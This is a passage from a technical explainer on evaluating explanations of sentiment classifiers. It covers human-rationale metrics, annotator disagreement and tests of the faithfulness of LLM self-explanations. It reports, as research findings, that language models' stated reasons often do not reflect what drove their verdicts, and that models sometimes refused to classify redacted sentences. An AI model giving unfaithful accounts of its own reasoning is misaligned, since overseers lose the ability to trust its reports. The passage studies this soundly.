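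The treebank's word labels may also favour LAFA because they describe a word's usual sentiment, and borrowing from other reviews probably moves a word's score towards its usual role and away from its role in this sentence. Zhang and colleagues argue that the borrowing doesn't make LAFA less faithful, because the classifier learned from the same dataset. But those other reviews are not part of the input that produced this prediction. A program that looked up the treebank's labels would reach a correlation of 1 without running the classifier.

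Arras and colleagues object to this kind of reference because the labels ignore the rest of the sentence. Readers who rate the words of "not good" separately label "good" positive and "not" roughly neutral, which makes "good" the important word. But if a classifier labels "good" positive and "not good" negative, "not" had a large effect, so a faithful explanation should disagree with the word labels. In the negated phrases they built, the negation also had a larger absolute score than the positive word.

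The toy classifier shows that correct explanation scores can correlate negatively with human labels. Suppose readers place "funny" one step from neutral, "not" at neutral and "dreadful" two steps away. For "funny, not dreadful", the Shapley values are 1.5, 1 and 0, and the leave-one-out scores are 1.5, 3 and 2. Both sets of scores are exactly right for this classifier, yet each has a correlation of −0.65 with the readers' labels.

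Phrase labels can reduce the problem. An evaluator could exclude sentences in which a phrase has the opposite polarity to its strongest word and compute the correlation on the rest. But they don't automatically solve it. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) describes a rule for turning phrase labels into one rationale per sentence. The rule works down the tree from the whole sentence and includes a phrase if its label is further from neutral than any label inside it.

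The rule for building rationales from readers' ratings keeps amplifiers but can drop a negation that reverses the meaning. If readers rate "good" at 1 and "very good" at 2, the whole phrase goes into the rationale. But if they rate "not good" at −1, only "good" goes in, because the phrase is no further from neutral than "good" alone. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) builds its treebank rationales the same way, so its results have the same limitation.

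### Rationales marked by annotators

Annotators who mark words in a complete sentence can take negation into account. For *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022) asked ten data scientists to mark the words that conveyed the sentiment in 1,973 Rotten Tomatoes sentences. In "none of this is very original, and it isn't particularly funny", the labelers agreed on "none", "is", "n't" and "funny", and at least one also marked "original".

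The usual scores compare the set of words E in the explanation with the set H that people marked:

intersection over union (IoU) = |E ∩ H| / |E ∪ H|

precision = |E ∩ H| / |E|

recall = |E ∩ H| / |H|

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The combined list has five words, including "original" and "funny". An explanation that picks out only these two has an IoU of 2/5 = 0.4, a precision of 1, a recall of 0.4 and a token F1 of 0.57. The list of words that the labelers agreed on has four words and includes "funny" but not "original", so against this list the explanation's IoU falls to 0.2 and its token F1 to 0.33. The choice of list can therefore affect the scores as much as the choice of attribution method.

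On a single sentence, token F1 always equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so reporting both adds little. Their averages over many sentences can still rank methods differently, particularly when the evaluator uses a cut-off. The common measure IOU-F1 has two versions. *ERASER* counts a marked passage as found if the overlap exceeds 0.5 and calculates an F1 score from these matches. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, instead report the share of sentences with an IoU of at least 0.5.

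These measures require a rationale, so the evaluator has to decide how many top-scored words to keep. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids that choice by combining precision and recall at every cut-off. The evaluation toolkit by Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measures plausibility with AUPRC, token F1 and IOU-F1.

### Disagreement between annotators

People don't agree closely enough to provide a single correct rationale. In El Zini and colleagues' data, the labelers' combined list averaged 3.1 words per sentence, but the list of words they all marked averaged only 0.9. The second list was empty for 934 of the 1,891 sentences. In 82 of these, the labelers marked nothing because the sentiment depended on outside knowledge, as in "not even the hanson brothers can save it". In the other 852, or 45% of all sentences, people marked words but did not all agree on any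 of them.

Annotators appear to agree more on the full-length film reviews in *ERASER*. Two annotators marked passages in 96 reviews, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). However, *ERASER* compares each annotator with a majority vote that includes their own marks, which makes agreement look higher than comparing the two annotators directly would.

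Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues asked whether rationales differ by annotators' age and ethnicity. They collected rationales for 263 SST-2 sentences from 156 Black, Latino and White annotators, split by ethnicity and into younger and older adults to make six groups. One person from each group labelled each sentence and marked the evidence for their label. The team compared rationales on the 152 sentences that all six people labelled the same way.

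They then fine-tuned 16 transformers and explained their predictions with LRP and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. Across their sentiment datasets, the explanations generally matched older or White annotators best. On SST-2, the explanations matched older annotators better than younger ones among Black and Latino annotators, but matched younger annotators better among White annotators.

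These differences are hard to interpret because overall agreement was low. The average token F1 across the 16 models was 0.29, and the average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. Both the explanations and the human rationales contained about 30% of the words, so randomly chosen words would also have scored about 0.3. Each group also had only one annotator per sentence, so group differences are hard to separate from individual ones. The study provides stronger evidence that the score depends on who marked the words than that classifiers rely on the same words as a particular group.

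### Are plausible explanations more faithful?

*ERASER* allows a direct comparison on film reviews, because it reports agreement with people alongside the deletion measures for the same classifier, a BERT model with an LSTM on top:

| Method | AUPRC with human rationales (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
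| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The three methods rank in opposite orders on comprehensiveness and human agreement. LIME agrees with people barely more than random scores do, yet deleting its top words lowers the predicted probability the most. The deletion test may favor LIME and occlusion, and three methods on one classifier are too few to establish a general rule. Still, the results show that the most plausible method need not be the most faithful.

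El Zini and colleagues found a similar split with eight classifiers trained on IMDB. Anchors agreed best with the human rationales, while LIME scored highest on faithfulness, measured as the classifier's accuracy when given only the explanation's words. BERT's accuracy was 92.6% on LIME's words, 87.6% on SHAP's and 67.3% on those from Anchors.

This test does not measure faithfulness well, because it compares the new predictions with the correct labels instead of the classifier's original predictions. If the classifier misread a review, a faithful explanation should reproduce the mistake and would therefore score lower. Selecting few words can also lower an explanation's score on this test while raising its precision against the human rationales. El Zini and colleagues report that LIME's words generally raised accuracy above that of the original classifiers, but the original accuracies come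 from IMDB reviews and the new ones from Rotten Tomatoes sentences.

Averages like these show whether the more plausible methods are also more faithful. Basu and Chakraborty tested whether, within a single method, the explanations that match human rationales more closely are also more faithful. They measured the IoU between each explanation's top 20% of tokens and the human rationale, then correlated it with how often the explanation beat the same number of random words.

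None of the six correlations, covering attention and gradient scores for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, was detectably different from zero. They ranged from −0.018 to 0.033, each based on 351 to 493 items. With about 400 items, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. Noise may also have hidden a relationship, since an overlap of a few words can take only a few values and 50 random comparisons give an imprecise win rate.

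The items came from e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, rather than from reviews. Its annotation rules depended on the answer. For "neutral" pairs, for example, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence, so an explanation lost credit for highlighting the first sentence even if the model relied on it. Film-review annotators had no such restriction, and the sentiment words they notice may be the ones a classifier uses. The correlation could therefore be higher on the treebank, but this would have to be measured.

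### What the comparison is good for

Agreement with people is a reasonable measure when the aim is to help readers. A site that highlights a few words to justify a "positive" label needs readers to recognise those words as praise. Asking readers directly may be better than comparing word lists. In *SelfExplain* (2021), 14 judges compared explanations of predictions for 50 SST-2 sentences. Among other things, they judged which explanations were easier to understand and which increased their trust in the prediction. The SelfExplain method did best, but such ratings measure only plausibility.

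A high score is weaker evidence that the explanations will help the site's readers if those readers differ from the people who marked the rationales.

A developer can also sort reviews by overlap and start with the lowest scores to find those in which the classifier may rely on different evidence than people do. In the IMDB review whose prediction flipped when "7/10" became "4/10", an annotator would probably mark the praise instead of the rating. A faithful explanation would mark the rating, and the low overlap would lead the developer to a real shortcut. Changing the explanation to match the annotator would hide that shortcut.

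A low score alone cannot show whether the classifier or the explanation is at fault. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found that larger models were generally more accurate, but their explanations tended to match human judgements less well. Larger models may rely on different words, or the attribution methods may work less well on them. On SST-2, the decline was statistically significant with attention rollout but not with LRP, even though both methods explained the same classifiers. The choice of method may therefore account for part of the trend.

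The edits used to diagnose reliance on polarised words can usually distinguish the two possibilities. The developer compares the effect of changing the highlighted words with that of changing the words people marked. If the logit moves only when the highlighted words change, the classifier relies on evidence that people would not use.

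## Checking a language model's own account of which words mattered

When the classifier is a prompted language model, it can also write its own explanation. An evaluator can ask it to list the important words, score every word, or rewrite the review so that the predicted sentiment flips. This is convenient when the model runs on a company's servers and returns only text. If the model's weights are open, the evaluator can also compute gradient and attention scores.

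The model generates its account as new text, which need not match how it reached its verdict. A model trained on large amounts of human writing may name "dreadful" because people usually would, whether or not the word affected its verdict. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports this mismatch in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The words the models picked out correlated highly with human judgement but did not always describe the decision fully or accurately.

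### Hiding the words that the model listed

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, propose a self-consistency test that needs only the model's text output:

1. Ask the model for the review's sentiment. The prompt allows "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown", and warns that some words may be redacted.
2. In a new session, ask it to list the most important words, such that the sentiment can't be determined without them.
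3. Replace those words in the review with a marker that reads "REDACTED".
4. In another new session, repeat the question from step 1 with the redacted review.

The list passes if the model can no longer identify the sentiment. Each step needs a new session because earlier messages are part of the model's input and could influence its answer.

One of their IMDB examples is a review of a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. The reviewer calls the film "awful" and "the worst film I have seen in a long time", and complains that it seems to be set in America and that Kelly has an Irish accent. Llama 2, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, correctly labelled the review negative. The team also asked it to redact the important words itself and, separately, to make the review positive with as few edits as possible:

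| Request | What the model produced | Second verdict | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the important words | "Awful" and "worst" | Negative | Fail |
| Redact the important words | A review without "aKelly" (a typing error in the original), "America" and "Irish" | Negative | Fail |
| Make the review positive | An almost entirely new review that calls the film a "must-see" | Positive | Pass |

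The list does not meet the request for words without which the sentiment can't be determined, because the complaints about the setting and the accent are still there. But "awful" and "worst" may have influenced the verdict, just as either adjective in "a dreadful, awful film" can matter even when the other is enough by itself. A list that met the request might have to include most of the review.

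The redaction is harder to defend because it left both "awful" and "worst" in place. It also shares no words with the list, although the same model produced both for the same review. When the team reworded the request to ask what "you" or "a human" could determine, the model hid seven words but still left "awful" and "worst".

The rewrite passes, but it changed nearly every word, so it shows very little about which ones mattered. A differently worded request produced a closer edit, which changed "awful" to "fantastic" and "worst" to "best". It also swapped Australia with America and gave Kelly an Australian accent. As with human edits, the evaluator would have to undo these changes in different combinations to find out which ones flipped the verdict.

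### Results on IMDB

Madsen and colleagues ran the test on IMDB with five chat models from 2023. Rewrites were the most faithful type of explanation for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral 7B, and redactions for Falcon 40B. Mistral's lists did far better than those of any other model, including one ten times its size. Mistral's rewrites also passed consistently, but those by the Falcon models did not.

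These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. The differences between the models are still a reason to test each one separately, and not to assume that a model whose rewrites pass will also produce reliable word lists.

The team kept only reviews that the model had classified correctly. Otherwise, if the model had labelled a positive review negative, the unchanged review could pass as the negative rewrite. An evaluator can instead keep the misclassified reviews and ask for a rewrite that reverses the model's own label. Those reviews are worth keeping because developers most want explanations of the model's errors.

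A model can pass this test without any access to its own workings. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model that imitates people well, both in classifying and in explaining, would be consistent anyway. An evaluator could check for this by running the same test with a list from a different model. If that list passes just as often, the model's own account gives no more insight into its verdicts than the other model's list does.

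### Scores from ChatGPT

A list does not rank its words, so Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to score every word from −1 to 1. They used 100 test sentences from the treebank and two prompts. One asked for the scores before the verdict, and the other asked for the verdict first. They compared ChatGPT's scores with occlusion and LIME:

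| Prompt and source of the scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Verdict flips when the top word is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first: ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Scores first: LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Scores first: occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% |
| Verdict first: ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |
| Verdict first: LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
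| Verdict first: occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |

ChatGPT's scores did about as well as LIME's and took almost no extra computation, whereas LIME needed an average of 183 altered sentences and about 20 minutes per explanation. However, the three sets of scores differed greatly on which words mattered. The comparison also has no random baseline, so all three could be only slightly better than chance.

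The measures are weak here because ChatGPT did not provide probabilities. The team instead used the confidence ChatGPT stated in its answer, which was usually a round number and often did not change when words were deleted. For "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", the confidence was 0.90. It fell to 0.80 after the team deleted "ever" and "greatest", and was still 0.80 when only "One of the, movies" remained. With the scores-first prompt, deleting a single word left the confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words, so occlusion gave all of them a score of zero.

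ChatGPT's word scores were also round numbers. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but only 2.72 different scores when ChatGPT gave the scores before its verdict and 5.69 when it gave the verdict first. In a sentence that recommends an Oscar for "this wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", "wonderful" scored 1 and five words tied at 0.5. A rationale made of the top three words would include "wonderful" and any two of those five, so there are ten equally valid rationales. Huang and colleagues broke ties at random. An evaluator who does this should repeat the random choice several times and report how much the result varies.

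Giving ChatGPT examples whose scores had more decimal places did not solve the problem. In one test, "great" had a score of 0.825 in the examples and one occurrence of "the" had 0.033. ChatGPT then gave the same scores to those words in a new review, and gave 0.033 to many other words. Scores with more decimal places can therefore look more precise without being more informative.

### The prompt as part of the classifier

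In the "conflicted soldier" review, "conflicted" scored −0.5 when the model gave its scores before its verdict and 0.8 when it gave the verdict first. Huang and colleagues treat each prompt as creating a different classifier, because the instructions are part of the input and can change the verdict, so the two scores do not necessarily contradict each other.

ChatGPT's accuracy was 92% when it only had to classify the sentence. When it also had to score the words, accuracy was 85% with the scores before the verdict and 88% with the scores after it. When it had to list a few top words, accuracy was 80% with the words first and 83% with the verdict first. Each percentage point represents one sentence, so the smaller gaps may be noise, but the drop from 92% to 80% suggests that asking for an explanation changed some verdicts.

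An evaluator comparing the model's scores with occlusion therefore has to use the same prompt for both. Huang and colleagues kept the request for an explanation in the prompt even when they needed only the confidence for an altered sentence. Evaluators should not use a list from one prompt to explain verdicts from another. Madsen and colleagues' test has a mild version of this problem, since the model writes its list in a session that does not contain its verdict.

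The effect of prompt wording varies. Changing the marker to "REMOVED" or asking what a human would answer hardly affected the pass rates for Llama 2 70B, but in the ICE experiments, GPT-2's results differed greatly across five wordings of the same sentiment question. Evaluators should test several wordings and report the range of results.

### What the redaction marker gives away

Classifying a redacted review is also a different task from classifying the original. The marker shows the model that a word is missing, and the surrounding text may show what kind of word it was. In "It is the REDACTED film I have seen in a long time", the missing word is almost certainly a superlative, and complaints earlier in the review would suggest a negative one, such as "worst".

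Offering "unknown" as an answer creates another problem, because differences in pass rates between models may partly reflect how often they guess. A model that answered "unknown" whenever it saw a marker would pass with any list, and one that always guessed would fail even with a perfect list. Huang and colleagues instead told ChatGPT to do its best even if a sentence made no sense, because models sometimes refused to answer without this guidance.

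Madsen and colleagues found that mentioning redaction in the prompt barely affected Llama 2's accuracy on complete reviews. But complete reviews contain no redaction markers, so this doesn't show whether the markers distort the results. Madsen and colleagues also argue that the markers are harmless because word lists and the model's own redactions gave similar results. However, both types of explanation put the same marker into the text, so it could distort both results in the same way.

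A random baseline would help here too. The evaluator redacts the same number of randomly chosen unlisted words and repeats the question. If the model answers "unknown" just as often, the list has not identified especially important words. This comparison also exposes very long lists, because hiding almost any large share of a review will make its sentiment hard to determine.

### Reviews rewritten by the model

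In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked newer open-weight models to classify each of 500 SST-2 sentences and then revise it to get the opposite label. In a second version of the prompt, they asked the model to name the words behind its label first and then change only those.

In the table, "valid" is the share of completed rewrites that got the intended verdict in a session without the earlier messages. "Changed" is the edit distance of the valid rewrites, as a percentage of the longer text's length:

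| Model | Free rewrite: valid | Free rewrite: changed | Words named first: valid | Words named first: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 42% | 80% | 24% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 94% | 42% | 83% | 66% |
| Mistral (7B) | 84% | 76% | 95% | 71% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 98% | 48% | 83% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 98% | 59% | 73% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 99% | 72% | 86% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B) | 92% | 49% | 76% | 47% |

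Most models can flip their own verdict when there is no limit on how much they can change. The second prompt is closer to a test of a word-level explanation, and validity falls under it for six of the seven models. Mistral 7B seems to be the exception, but it completed only 70% of its rewrites under the second prompt, compared with 85% under the first, and its valid rewrites fell from about 71% to 67% of all 500 sentences.

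The fall has at least two possible causes. The models may have named the wrong words or too few of them, or they may have named the right words but replaced them with ones too weak to flip the verdict. The large edits also suggest that some models changed words they had not named. Llama 3.3 changed more text under the second prompt than under the first. An evaluator could check for this by comparing the changed words with the named ones, and could exclude rewrites that changed anything else.

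The team also measured validity with the earlier messages left in the session. The DeepSeek model's validity fell from 92% to 54% with free rewrites, and Gemma 2 9B's rose from 73% to 95% when the models named words first. Earlier messages can make an explanation look better or worse, which supports the rule of using a new session.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes a similar trade-off between flipping the verdict and keeping the edit small. By default, models tended to produce rewrites that flipped the verdict trivially. They did not try to predict their own response to the edited text unless prompted, and prompting them did not significantly improve the results. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* is more positive, reporting that rewrites can be both faithful and close to the original, but it concludes that each one needs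 checking. Checking a rewrite takes only one more run of the classifier.

### The highest possible pass rate

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked two versions of the chat model Tulu 2 for the single most important word in tweets labelled positive or negative. A word passed if hiding it changed the verdict. On 1,000 tweets, 12.4% of the smaller model's answers passed, and 13.4% of the larger model's. A low pass rate may mean that the task was impossible, because there may be no single word that changes the verdict when hidden.

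The team then hid each word in turn and chose the one that lowered the verdict's probability the most. Hiding that word flipped the verdict only 34.2% of the time for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger. With two labels, this should be close to the highest rate possible for a one-word answer, because if hiding any word flips the verdict, hiding the one with the largest effect will. The smaller model's own answers therefore reached about 36% of the possible rate, and the larger model's about 44%. These results are still poor, but much better than the pass rates of 12% and 13% make them look.

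Training on the most influential words raised the pass rate on separate tweets from 12.0% to 30.0% for the smaller model and from 14.0% to 25.5% for the larger. Training on the correct sentiment labels hardly changed the pass rate. The models may have learned something about their own behaviour, or just which kinds of word usually change a sentiment classification. After training, the larger model's successful answers often included "not", "no" and "hate". A fixed list of such words would be a useful baseline.

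### Omissions and false attributions

A single pass or fail for the whole list does not show which words were missing or unnecessary. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measure these errors separately. Their task is question answering, where they remove a piece of supplied information and see whether the answer changes, but the measures also work for words:

omission rate = share of influential words that the model did not list

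false-attribution rate = share of non-influential words that it listed

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) / 2

To adapt their procedure, the evaluator redacts one word and has the model classify the review four times, since its verdicts may vary between runs. The word is influential if the model gives its original verdict at most once, and non-influential if it does so at least three times. If it does so twice, the word counts as neither.

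In the toy review "funny, not dreadful", only "not" is influential. Here is how four possible lists would score:

| Words listed | Omission rate | False-attribution rate | Balanced accuracy | Verdict flips when the whole list is hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| "not", "dreadful" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | No |
| All three words | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| "funny", "dreadful" | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

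Listing every word no longer gives an advantage, because it scores 0.5, the same as listing none. The bottom row shows how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. Hiding both "funny" and "dreadful" leaves only "not" and flips the verdict, but hiding either one alone does not. Balanced accuracy misses such combinations because it is based on hiding one word at a time. In a review with several compliments, hiding single words may reveal no influential ones, so the evaluator should pool words from many reviews and also test some pairs.

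### Reviews that the model may have seen

The treebank, including its word and phrase labels, has been public since 2013, and its sentences come from published reviews. A language model's training data may include any of this if it was collected from the web. Madsen and colleagues developed their prompts on training data and reported results on test data, so the prompts were not fitted to the test reviews, but the model's original training data may still have included those reviews.

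If a model has memorised a review, it may classify the review correctly with every sentiment word hidden, or fill in the hidden words from memory. The word list then correctly fails the test, because the model did not need those words. But the result does not show how the model classifies reviews that were not in its training data. Training on the treebank could also make the model's word scores look more plausible, because the model could repeat the treebank's word labels without using them to classify the review.

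An evaluator can check whether the model saw a treebank sentence in training by giving it the first half and asking it to continue. An exact continuation of a distinctive sentence is strong evidence that it did, but a different continuation does not rule it out. A better safeguard is to repeat the tests on reviews written after the model's training data ended, matched for length and with new human labels. If far more lists pass on the new reviews, the model may have kept its verdicts on the old ones partly from memory, although differences in the films and the writing could also contribute to the gap.
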